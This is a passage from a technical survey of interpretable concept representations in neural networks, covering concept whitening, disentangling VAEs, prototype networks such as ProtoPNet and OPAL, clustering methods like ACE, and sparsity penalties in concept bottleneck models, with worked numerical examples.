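In 2020 the main worry was that such a strict constraint would lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested this on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They took the concepts from cropped objects in another image collection, MS COCO, and started from networks that others had trained. They replaced one layer and trained for one more pass over the data, with three concepts at a time. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the network's top prediction was correct.

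| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

Going from three concepts to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The constraint has little effect on accuracy partly because whitening is an invertible change of coordinates, so it discards no information and later layers can adapt to it.

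To test how well concept whitening separates concepts, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with seven concepts. They divided the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the average for images of the same concept. A ratio near 1 means that two airplanes are hardly more alike in the network's representation than an airplane and a bed. The ratio averaged 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening.

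They also trained an ordinary network with an extra loss for classifying the seven concepts along seven of its axes. Its ratio was 0.85, barely better than with no concept training. A classifier can separate two concepts that point in almost the same direction, because they only have to lie on different sides of a boundary. This result is the basis for Rudin and colleagues' warning that accurate concept scores do not guarantee disentanglement.

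Because the concept examples only rotate the axes, the module also shows how much of a concept a layer contains. In the second layer of ResNet18, the images that scored highest for "airplane" had a white or grey object on a blue background, and those for "bed" had warm colours. By the sixteenth layer, the top images showed actual airplanes and beds. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but higher for "bed" in the later ones.

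Chen and colleagues tested whether the network uses a concept by shuffling the values on that concept's axis among the test images and measuring how much the error grew. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the network worse at recognizing airfields but not bedrooms.

### Concepts that occur together

Whitening changes the meaning of an axis when two concepts are correlated. In the earlier example of 100 rooms, beds and lamps have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose that a layer has only two axes and records both objects perfectly, and that the rooms themselves serve as the concept examples. Concept whitening then produces these scores:

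| Contents | Number of rooms | Bed axis | Lamp axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and lamp | 40 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Only a bed | 10 | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| Only a lamp | 10 | −1.58 | 1.58 |
| Neither | 40 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

The two axes are uncorrelated, as the method requires. But a room with only a bed scores twice as high on the bed axis as a room with a bed and a lamp, although the layer recorded the bed perfectly in both. The bed axis also has a different value for each of the four kinds of room, so anyone who knows these values can tell from this axis alone whether there is a lamp. Before whitening, the bed feature allowed only a guess about the lamp, so removing the correlation has made the feature less pure.

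Chen and colleagues recognise that full decorrelation may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest using groups of axes, with correlations allowed within a group but not between groups. In their example, beds and lamps would share a group for bedroom furniture.

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of model on artificial data with known concepts. They measured the purity of the features by comparing how well each one predicts the other concepts with how well the true concept labels predict one another. Concept bottlenecks had the purest features, though their scores can also carry hidden information. Features from concept whitening were at least as impure as those from methods with no concept labels.

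This is consistent with the 2020 results. Chen and colleagues measured purity by whether images of a concept rank above other images on its axis, and an axis can pass that test and still carry information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a non-linear classifier, which can detect patterns that a correlation misses, like the one in the table. But the models ranked in the same order when the concepts were independent, so forced decorrelation can't be the whole explanation. Another likely factor is that the concept examples never train the layers below, so nothing pushes unwanted information out of those layers.

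### Unnamed axes and related concepts

Most axes in a whitened layer have no assigned concept. The sixteenth layer of ResNet18 has 512 axes, and the main tests assigned concepts to at most seven at a time. The others still carry information that the network uses. In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions from 9,058 images, with two concepts: a patient under 20, and a lesion at least 10 millimetres wide. Shuffling the age axis made no difference, and the size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the axes. The most important axis had no assigned concept. Judging by the images that activated it most strongly, it seems to respond to the border of the lesion, which doctors consider important in recognising melanoma. The dataset had no labels for irregular borders, so giving that concept an axis would have required a physician to annotate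 the images.

Adding many more concepts is slow because every update of Q needs examples of each. It also brings in concepts that resemble each other. In *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 21 classes from agriculture, arranged in a tree with "apple" above "Melrose apple" and "Fuji apple", for example. They changed the objective so that examples of a broad concept also activate the axes of the narrower concepts under it. They also added a loss that keeps siblings in the tree apart, but closer to each other than to their cousins. This loss works much like the losses that separate prototypes in cluster-based models.

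In their tests, plain concept whitening put nearly all the images in the same corner of the plane formed by the Melrose and Fuji axes. In the fourth layer, its top five images for "Melrose apple" all showed weeds. The tree version separated the two kinds of apple much better. Both versions classified about 69% of the images correctly with a ResNet50, and the difference between them was much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The evidence for better separation comes mainly from plots of a few concepts, and 21 axes are only a small part of such a layer. The tree version also keeps the whitening step, so the difficulty with beds and lamps remains.

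Other researchers have applied the method beyond photographs. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) adapts it to networks that process molecules as graphs, with axes for molecular properties. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to a family of crystals. Whitening can also help without retraining the network. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), linear classifiers trained on a network's activations are less affected by accidental correlations if the activations are whitened first.

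### Looking for axes without labels

Without concept examples, a designer needs some other reason to prefer one set of axes. Most work on this problem assumes that the data comes from a few independent factors, such as an object's size, position and colour, and looks for features that are also independent.

The usual model is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. An encoder turns an image x into a short code z, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. The encoder does not give an exact code. For each coordinate it gives a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. Training maximises

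E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a set of independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). A plain VAE has β = 1, while the β-VAE, introduced in 2017, uses a larger value.

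The second term penalizes the coordinates for carrying information about the image. If the encoder gives a coordinate a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every image, the coordinate carries no information and the penalty is zero. For a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8. With β = 4 this becomes about 15, so the network will use the coordinate only if doing so improves the reconstruction by more than that.

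Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that this price contains a penalty on dependence between the coordinates. Averaged over all images, the KL term splits into three parts, which *Disentangled Representation Learning with Wasserstein Total Correlation* (2019) lists as follows:

- the mutual information between image and code, which is how much the code reveals about which image it came from
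- the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × … × q(z_d)), which is zero only if the coordinates are independent over the whole dataset
- the distance of each single coordinate from its reference bell curve.

Raising β penalises all three terms, including the information the decoder uses to reconstruct the input. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) therefore keeps the VAE objective and subtracts only an extra multiple of the total correlation. Its model, FactorVAE, estimates the total correlation with a second network, while Chen, Li and colleagues' β-TCVAE estimates it by sampling.

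*Disentangling by Factorising* also warns that low total correlation is not sufficient for disentanglement. A code that doesn't depend on the image has a total correlation of zero. But features that perfectly indicate beds and lamps in the 100 rooms have a total correlation of 0.28 bits, so the penalty pushes the model away from them.

### Why independence cannot pick the axes

Even if the true factors are independent, there is a more basic problem. Suppose that pictures of a disc vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂, and that the two are independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

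u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ also follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder that receives u can turn it back into z and then draw the same disc. It produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, but from a code in which u₁ means "larger and brighter" and u₂ means "smaller and brighter". No method can identify the original code from the pictures alone.

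Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set z of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed together without changing its distribution. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but changing any factor changes every coordinate of f(z).

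The problem is easy to see with bell curves because a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Factors spread evenly over a square don't have this symmetry, since turning the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. But we can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The points fill the square evenly again, but the factors are now mixed. This mixing is non-linear, so the theorem doesn't contradict the classical result that independent sources can be recovered from a linear mixture if they are not bell curves. Images generally involve non-linear mixing, which the classical result doesn't cover.

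Whitening alone also leaves the rotation undetermined, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. Concept whitening uses labeled examples of each concept to choose the rotation. A method without labels needs another way to choose it.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers arbitrary data, whereas real data may have structure that leads a particular model to the true factors rather than to a mixture. More data alone would not help, since the theorem holds even for an unlimited number of images. A designer who relies on such structure needs a reason to think that the model's inductive biases fit the data.

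### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well the methods worked in practice. They combined six variants of the VAE with six penalty strengths, seven datasets of simple pictures and 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The factors behind every picture were known, so the researchers could score how well each model separated them.

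The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed. A β-VAE that learns a clean "size" axis with one seed may therefore not learn it with another.

Identifying the runs that happened to separate the factors well required labels. Neither reconstruction error nor estimated total correlation consistently predicted how well a model had separated them. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the settings on one labelled dataset and using them on another. This did at least as well as a random choice in 59% of trials, or 55% when the disentanglement metric also changed.

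Stronger independence penalties made the random draws from the encoder less dependent, as intended. But people normally use the encoder's mean as the feature, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. The exception was the variant DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the means. Anyone who enforces independence should therefore check it on the feature values that readers will see.

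Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues are cautious about this result because few of their models separated the factors well.

Even a few labels help disentangle the factors. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) showed that a very small number of labelled examples can be used to choose among models trained without labels. Adding the labels to the training loss worked better still. Both approaches worked even when the labels were imprecise or covered only some of the factors.

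### Pairs in place of labels

Sometimes it is easier to collect pairs of related inputs than to name what is in them. Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm share most of their factors, since one joint may have moved while the lighting and background stayed the same.

Such pairs break the symmetry in the disc example. Two pictures that differ only in size have the same z₂ but different z₁, while in the mixed code they differ in both u₁ and u₂. A model that must keep some coordinates the same within each pair can therefore use the original code but not the mixed one.

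Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turned this into a theorem. With unlimited pairs, every model that fits the data and meets the assumptions recovers the true factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each (which need not be linear). It does not need to know which factors changed in a pair, only how many. The main assumptions are these:

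- The factors are continuous, independent and identically distributed.
- The function from factors to images is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- For every factor, there is some chance that two randomly chosen pairs have that factor, and no other, in common among the factors that stayed the same.

The first condition excludes the correlated beds and lamps, and the second excludes cases in which one object completely hides another. The last condition fails if two factors always change together. If every video that moves a lamp also moves its shadow, the pairs give no reason to put the lamp and shadow on separate axes.

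In practice the number of changed factors is usually unknown, so the training method estimates it. It encodes both images, computes the KL divergence between the two encodings for each coordinate, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences. If the five divergences are 0.05, 2.0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.6, the threshold is 1.025, and the method treats the first, third and fourth coordinates as shared because they fall below it. It replaces each shared coordinate with the average of the two encodings, so that both images use the same value, and then trains on both images with the β-VAE loss.

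Locatello, Poole and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images and compared them with 9,000 trained on single images. The five datasets included photographs of a real robotic arm. The models that estimated the shared factors in this way separated the factors better and more consistently than the single-image models. They mostly worked best with β = 1, without the additional penalty. The reconstruction loss on pairs was also good enough to choose among the runs without labels. Pairs that differed in fewer factors gave better results.

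Labels for which factors changed within each pair are useful only if they are complete. Results generally improved when exactly one factor changed and it was labeled. When several factors changed but only one was labeled, an older method that relied on the labels did considerably worse. If the labels are incomplete, it may be better to ignore them.

People can also provide weak supervision by making simple comparisons. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, Chen and Batmanghelich (2019) had users say whether two examples are similar in one factor, which substantially improved disentanglement. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses three kinds of information: labels for some of the factors, pairs that share a known factor, and pairs ranked by how much of a factor each example has. Ranking suits concepts such as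 age or tumour size because nobody has to choose a threshold.

The evidence for training on pairs is mixed. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' comparison, single features from models trained on pairs were sometimes less pure than those from models trained without supervision, but less unwanted information was spread across sets of features. The single features from models trained on pairs also predicted the named concepts less well, perhaps partly because a model can find the factors that vary in its data without finding the ones that people chose to name.

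Pairs also help with language models. Mueller and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders trained on the difference between the activations of two sentences in which some concepts change. The match between the features and the true concepts stayed steady even when two concepts were completely correlated in the training data. Linear classifiers matched the concepts better overall, but the match began to decline once the correlation passed 0.5.

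### Choosing a route

The choice depends mostly on what labels a designer can get.

| Available information | Suitable method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Example inputs for each named concept | Concept whitening | Uncorrelated axes in one layer, turned towards the examples. An axis may still carry other concepts. |
| Concept labels for the training inputs | Concept bottleneck | A label that depends only on the concept scores. The scores may carry other information. |
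| Pairs that differ in a few factors | VAE trained on pairs | The true factors, up to order and rescaling, if the theorem's assumptions hold. The axes have no names. |
| A few labelled inputs | VAE, with the labels used in training or to choose a run | No general guarantee, but better results than without labels in tests. |
| Neither labels nor pairs | β-VAE or FactorVAE | No guarantee about which axes the model finds. |

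If the concepts have names and people can recognise them, examples or labels are the better choice, because they determine both where an axis points and what it is called. Concept whitening suits a designer who wants to keep an existing network and see what one of its layers contains, as long as the chosen concepts are not strongly correlated. If people must be able to correct the concepts by hand, a bottleneck is safer.

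Pairs are more useful when nobody knows the right concepts in advance but the data come from a video or an experiment in which only a few things change at a time. Someone still has to look at each axis and decide what it represents. With neither labels nor pairs, it makes sense to train several models with different seeds, treat their axes as candidates, and use any labelling effort to choose among them.

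## Grouping concepts as clusters in feature space

A model can represent a concept as a region of the feature space instead of a single axis, and score each input by how close it lies to the region's centre. Some networks learn these centres during training as prototypes, which people can view as pieces of training images. Researchers can also cluster the activations of a trained network and look for what the members of each cluster have in common. Neither approach needs labels for individual concepts. However, concepts in real networks often spread out, overlap or split into several regions, and inputs that lie close together don't always look alike to people.

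### How ProtoPNet compares parts of a picture

Most prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, much as a birdwatcher might identify a clay-coloured sparrow by its head and wing bars.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, each with its own activation vector z. A prototype is a vector p of the same length. ProtoPNet converts the distance between the two into a similarity score:

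s(z, p) = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε))

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. A patch at a squared distance of 4 from the prototype scores log(5/4), or about 0.2, and one at 0.25 scores log(1.25/0.25), or about 1.6. The score rises steeply near the prototype and reaches about 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so the matching part can be anywhere in the picture.

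In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype for that species' head scored 3.95, while a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.45. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Each of the 200 bird species has ten prototypes, and for each species, a final linear layer computes a weighted sum of all 2,000 scores.

### The three stages of training

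In the first stage, ProtoPNet learns the prototypes together with the layers below them. It minimises the classification error plus λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep, where

Clst = average over images of the smallest ‖z − p‖², for prototypes p of the image's own class

Sep = −(average over images of the smallest ‖z − p‖²), for prototypes p of all other classes

Suppose an image's closest prototype from its own class is at a squared distance of 0.25, and its closest prototype from any other class is at 4. The image then contributes 0.25 to the cluster cost (Clst) and −4 to the separation cost (Sep). Training lowers the total by moving the image's patches closer to the prototypes of its own class and further from the rest. During this stage, the final-layer weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class.

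The cluster cost makes the regions compact, but ten copies of the same head prototype would fully satisfy it. The separation cost encourages disentanglement only between classes. It favours parts that are typical of one species, but does not separate a sparrow's head prototype from the same sparrow's wing prototype. It also discourages concepts shared by several species, because it penalises a "red throat" prototype that belongs to one species whenever another red-throated species activates it.

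Later models add further loss terms. In *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, Narayanan and Bergen (2026) classify climate and satellite data with separate prototypes for each variable. Their diversity cost penalises prototypes that are closer together than a set minimum. The 2021 model TesNet makes the prototypes within each class nearly perpendicular to one another, as Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *This Looks Like Those*.

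| Training term | What it does | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster cost | Pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of its class | Compactness |
| Separation cost | Pushes patches away from the prototypes of other classes | Disentanglement between classes |
| Diversity cost | Pushes prototypes apart from each other | Disentanglement within a class |
| Orthogonality cost | Makes prototypes of a class point in perpendicular directions | Disentanglement within a class |

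Accuracy is a poor measure of whether these terms work. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) used whole sentences as prototypes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and removed one training term at a time. Accuracy stayed within one point of the original 82.5%. But when they also removed the two most important prototypes, accuracy fell to 62.2% in the model with a diversity cost and to 56.5% in the one without it. Fanconi and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the diversity cost makes prototypes cover different aspects of a class.

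In the second stage, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training image of the same class. Every prototype is then a viewable piece of a real photograph, but moving the prototypes can change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class leads by a wide enough margin. Both the movement limit and the required margin depend on a number δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by at most 22% of its distance from the image's closest patch. With ten prototypes per class, the winning class must then lead by 2 × 10 × log(1.5 × 1.5), or about 16.2. A smaller δ lowers the required lead only slightly, and it always stays above 13.8. The theorem therefore covers only predictions with a large lead, and it assumes that prototypes have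 no effect on the scores of other classes.

The third stage adjusts only the final layer. It puts an L1 penalty on the weights between each prototype and the classes other than its own, so most of these weights fall close to zero. If all of them reached zero, at most 2,000 of the 400,000 weights would be nonzero, ten for each species. This is meant to avoid explanations such as "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B".

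ProtoPNet needs only species labels, not labels for parts such as heads or wings. On cropped photographs of birds, adding prototypes to a network changed its accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 points, depending on the network. Some prototypes represented background such as leaves or sky. A program can find and remove these because their closest training patches usually come from several species.

### Showing several examples of a prototype

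A single patch often leaves the concept unclear, since a picture of a blue wing could stand for the colour, the shape or the texture. Ma and colleagues therefore turn each prototype into a ball with a centre and a radius, and show the training patches inside it. If the patches are all the same blue but differ in shape, the concept is probably the colour. All points inside the ball receive the same score. Projection is no longer necessary, because the ball already contains real patches.

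A ball with no training patches gives people nothing to look at, so Ma and colleagues removed such balls and refit the final layer. The ordinary cluster cost leaves many balls empty because it counts only the best-matching prototype for each image. Ma and colleagues replaced it with a top-k cluster cost, which sums the distances to the k closest prototypes of the correct class. They tested it on a network with 202 prototypes that different bird species could share.

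| k | Usable prototypes | Accuracy before removal (%) | Accuracy after removal and refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 85.2 | 67.7 |
| 3 | 85 | 85.3 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 108 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| 10 | 188 | 85.3 | 85.2 |

With k = 1, about three quarters of the prototypes had no picture, and removing them lowered the network's accuracy by more than 17 points. The accuracy before removal did not reveal this problem. The table doesn't show that the 188 prototypes are all different concepts, since several balls in the same place would also satisfy the top-k cost.

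With k = 10 and balls with a starting radius of 4.0, only 61 prototypes were usable and accuracy after removal was 81.5%. With a radius of 5.0, all 202 were usable and accuracy was 85.0%. However, Ma and colleagues warn that balls can become so large that their patches have little in common.

### Prototypes fixed before training

Learned prototypes have to adapt to a feature space that keeps changing during training. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing the prototypes before training and teaching the network to match them. Each class has five prototypes, and each prototype is a separate axis, so the feature space for 200 bird species has 1,000 perpendicular axes.

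At each position in the image grid, softmax turns the activations of all 1,000 channels into shares that add up to 1. Two prototypes therefore can't both have a share close to 1 in the same place, which encourages them to represent different parts. The model records the largest share each channel reaches in the image and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It then predicts the class with the closest anchor, a fixed point with the value 1/√5 on the class's own five axes and zero on all the others.

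A vector is closer to its class's anchor when it combines evidence from several parts. The distance is 1.05 with only one active prototype of the class, 0.67 with three equally active prototypes, and zero with five. A vector that uses only the axes of other classes is at a distance of 1.41. OPAL is therefore sparse across classes but, by design, not within the predicted class.

OPAL trains in a single stage, without cluster, separation or diversity losses. It classified 85.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same network without prototypes and 79.2% for ProtoPNet. On four of five datasets, it was more accurate than the eight other interpretable models in the comparison. When Carretero and colleagues removed the softmax, more of the prototypes became redundant.

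This design makes prototypes similar to concept whitening, since every part has its own axis. But OPAL's axes have no names, and classes can't share them, so two species with the same red throat need separate prototypes for it.

### Finding clusters in a finished network

Clustering can also reveal concepts in a network that nobody trained for the purpose. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, developed a method called ACE that finds the concepts behind one class at a time. It works in four steps:

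1. It divides about 50 images of the class into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. Small segments can capture textures, while larger ones can capture parts or whole objects.
2. It enlarges each segment to the size of a normal image and records the network's activations for it in one layer.
3. It groups the activation vectors with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. ACE then discards segments far from the centre of their cluster.
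4. It measures how often moving an image's activations towards the cluster's concept raises the score for the class.

For police vans, the important clusters included tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. When Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images, they found jerseys in 48. People choosing concepts in advance might not have included jerseys.

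Thirty people tested the clusters. They identified the intruder among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. People therefore recognized that the segments belonged together more reliably than they agreed on a name. Removing outliers probably made the intruder test easier, because it left only the most typical segments.

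Several later methods extend ACE. Because ACE treats each class separately, "wheel" may appear once for police vans and again for ambulances. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023) solves this by running k-means a second time on the cluster centres from all classes, which gives one shared set of concepts. Schwalbe describes a method from 2020 that adds criteria to the clustering, and another that arranges concepts in a hierarchy.

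### Why k-means is a very sparse code

k-means represents each input by the centre of its cluster. We can write this as x ≈ Ab, where the columns of the matrix A are the centres and b is a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. k-means chooses A and b to make the total squared error as small as possible. This is the same problem as learning a sparse dictionary, except that each input may use exactly one entry and the entry can't vary in strength. Every input therefore has an L0 of 1.

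Such a code is easy to read, but it can't combine concepts. In the earlier example of 100 rooms, suppose a layer records a bed as the first coordinate and a lamp as the second. Describing all the rooms without error takes four clusters: bed and lamp, only a bed, only a lamp, and neither. No single cluster contains all the rooms with a bed, so a person looking for them has to know which two clusters to combine. With ten concepts that can occur in any combination, k-means would need 1,024 clusters, whereas a dictionary that allows several active entries needs only ten entries.

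ACE largely avoids this problem by clustering segments instead of whole images, so a room can have one segment in the "bed" cluster and another in the "lamp" cluster. ProtoPNet similarly compares patches. But dividing an image doesn't separate concepts that occupy the same place. A segment that is both red and striped belongs to only one of ACE's clusters, which may represent the colour, the stripes or the combination. One solution is to use separate prototypes for different kinds of property. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) reviews one such model, LucidPPN, which has some prototypes for colour and others for texture.

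### Regions with a shape of their own

k-means looks only at the distance to each centre, which works badly when some concepts are broader than others. Suppose that one concept has its centre at 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and another has its centre at 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A point at 4 is closer to the narrow concept's centre, so k-means puts it there. But it is four standard deviations from that centre and only 1.3 from the broad one. If both concepts follow bell curves and are equally common, the point belongs to the broad concept with a probability of more than 99%.

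Gaussian prototypes use bell curves, which can have different widths in different directions. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary distance becomes less informative as the number of dimensions grows, because all points are far apart. Many networks therefore compare angles instead.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied the idea of Gaussian regions to two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They start from k-means and then learn a centre μₖ and ten directions of variation Wₖ for each region k. An activation vector in that region is

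x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where z contains the position along the ten directions. A vector can belong partly to several regions, with shares that add up to 1. The largest version has 32,000 regions.

Some regions were narrow, such as one that contained mostly the word "in" in different contexts. Others covered a broad subject such as films, and directions inside the region separated film genres. Even with 32,000 regions, most in Llama were broad, while most in Gemma were narrow. A concept such as emotion covered several neighbouring regions, so a region isn't necessarily a whole concept.

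Shafran and colleagues found both the regions and the variation inside them highly interpretable, whereas they could not directly interpret about 75% of a sparse autoencoder's active features from the context. Steering with the regions' centres also worked better than steering with the autoencoder's features in most settings. To steer, they replaced the activation vector x with (1 − α)x + αμ, where μ is a region's centre and α is between 0 and 1. This moves x towards real activations, while adding a feature's direction can push it into an empty part of the space. But setting α = 1 replaces every x with μ, which discards the other information in x.

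### How clusters fail

Clusters represent concepts well only if each concept occupies one compact region. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) tested this in six vision networks. Using images with outlined objects, they fitted a separate vector for each image to distinguish the object from its background. If a network had one sharp representation of "car", the vectors from different car images would be nearly the same.

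In an early layer of the object detector DETR, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A single concept could also split into groups, such as nearby and distant cars. Fitting one vector to the whole dataset hides these differences, and Mikriukov and colleagues found that 50 to 100 images are enough to average out the smaller groups. Requiring one cluster per named concept hides them too. Overlap can mean that the network confuses two concepts, but it can also reflect a real similarity between them, as Lee and colleagues note.

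The cluster cost also allows prototypes to repeat each other, which wastes space in an explanation. If three of a bird's ten prototypes show the same head, one piece of evidence looks like three. Diversity costs and OPAL's softmax reduce the problem. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) addresses a related problem, which arises because features such as horns and facial patterns have irregular shapes and may consist of separate pieces. It represents each prototype as a set of vectors and matches them to the image jointly, so that they don't all match the same part.

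The most serious problem is that a network's measure of similarity may differ from human judgement. Ghorbani and colleagues say that ACE depends above all on this measure being reliable. Lee and colleagues show a hierarchy of concepts from a small vision network that groups the dugong, a sea mammal, with snorkels and jellyfish, whereas the dictionary database WordNet places it with gazelles and elephants. The network seems to have grouped concepts by their typical backgrounds.

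Prototype networks can also treat image parts as similar when people would not. One network that Ma and colleagues examined matched the head of a brown thrasher with the blue head of a barn swallow. Fanconi and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG compression, which people may barely notice, led to misleading matches. When Ma and colleagues showed people ProtoPNet's explanations for two possible classes and asked which class the model had predicted, people answered correctly 51.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With several examples per prototype, the figure rose to 62.1%. The extra examples help people recognise a concept, but they don't change what the network treats as similar.

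### Axes and clusters compared

Axes are better for concepts that vary in degree along a line, such as the size of a tumour. Suppose that size increases along one direction in the feature space, and that a prototype sits at position 2. With ε = 0.0001, ProtoPNet's formula gives these scores:

| Position | Reading on an axis | Similarity to the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
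| 2 | 2 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

The similarity score can't distinguish a tumour that is smaller than the prototype from one that is larger. Several prototypes of different sizes would solve this, but a person would have to read them together. Axes also have limits. Lee and colleagues point out that a direction shows only where there is more of a concept, not how quickly the network's response changes. They expect the response to change gradually from a neutral face to a smile, but suddenly from intact glasses to broken ones. Some concepts form a loop, such as the days of the week, which seven clusters represent more naturally than one axis does. Shafran and colleagues combine clusters and axes by using regions to give the general subject and directions inside each region to give the degree.

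Axes also represent several concepts at once more easily than clusters do, because each axis can be active regardless of the others. Clusters can do this only if the concepts appear in different parts of the input, as with ACE's segments, or if the model has separate sets of clusters for different properties.

The main advantage of clusters is that they need fewer labels. Unlike concept whitening and concept bottlenecks, ProtoPNet and OPAL need only class labels. ACE needs a trained classifier and a few dozen images of a class, and Shafran and colleagues' method needs only activations. Someone still has to look at the clusters and name them. When nobody knows which concepts a network uses, it makes sense to start with clusters and then use the segments in recognisable clusters as examples for training an axis.

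## Limiting how many concepts each prediction uses

A concept bottleneck with thousands of named concepts is hard to read if every prediction uses most of them. Designers can limit the number in several places: the weights between concepts and classes, the concepts switched on for each input, the formula for the concept scores, and the concept set. A limit in one place often leaves the others dense. Allowing very few concepts also lowers accuracy a lot, and the remaining concepts may not be ones that appear in the image.

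### Penalties on the label layer

Many recent bottlenecks don't use hand-labelled concepts. Instead, a language model lists possible concepts for each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which gives matching images and texts similar vectors, computes the concept scores. Adding concepts then takes almost no extra work, so a bottleneck for ImageNet can have more than 4,000 concepts and more than four million weights in its label layer.

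To make most of these weights zero, designers usually add an elastic-net penalty to the label error:

λ × (α × Σ|w| + (1 − α) × ½Σw²)

Both sums run over all the weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between an L1 part and a squared part. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) and *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) both use α = 0.99, which is almost a pure L1 penalty.

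Only the L1 part produces exact zeros. Suppose one weight w would be 0.08 without a penalty, and the error grows as ½(w − 0.08)². An L1 penalty of strength 0.1 sets this weight to zero, because any nonzero value would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error. A weight that would be 0.3 becomes 0.2. A squared penalty of the same strength shrinks the two weights to about 0.07 and 0.27, so both concepts stay in the explanation.

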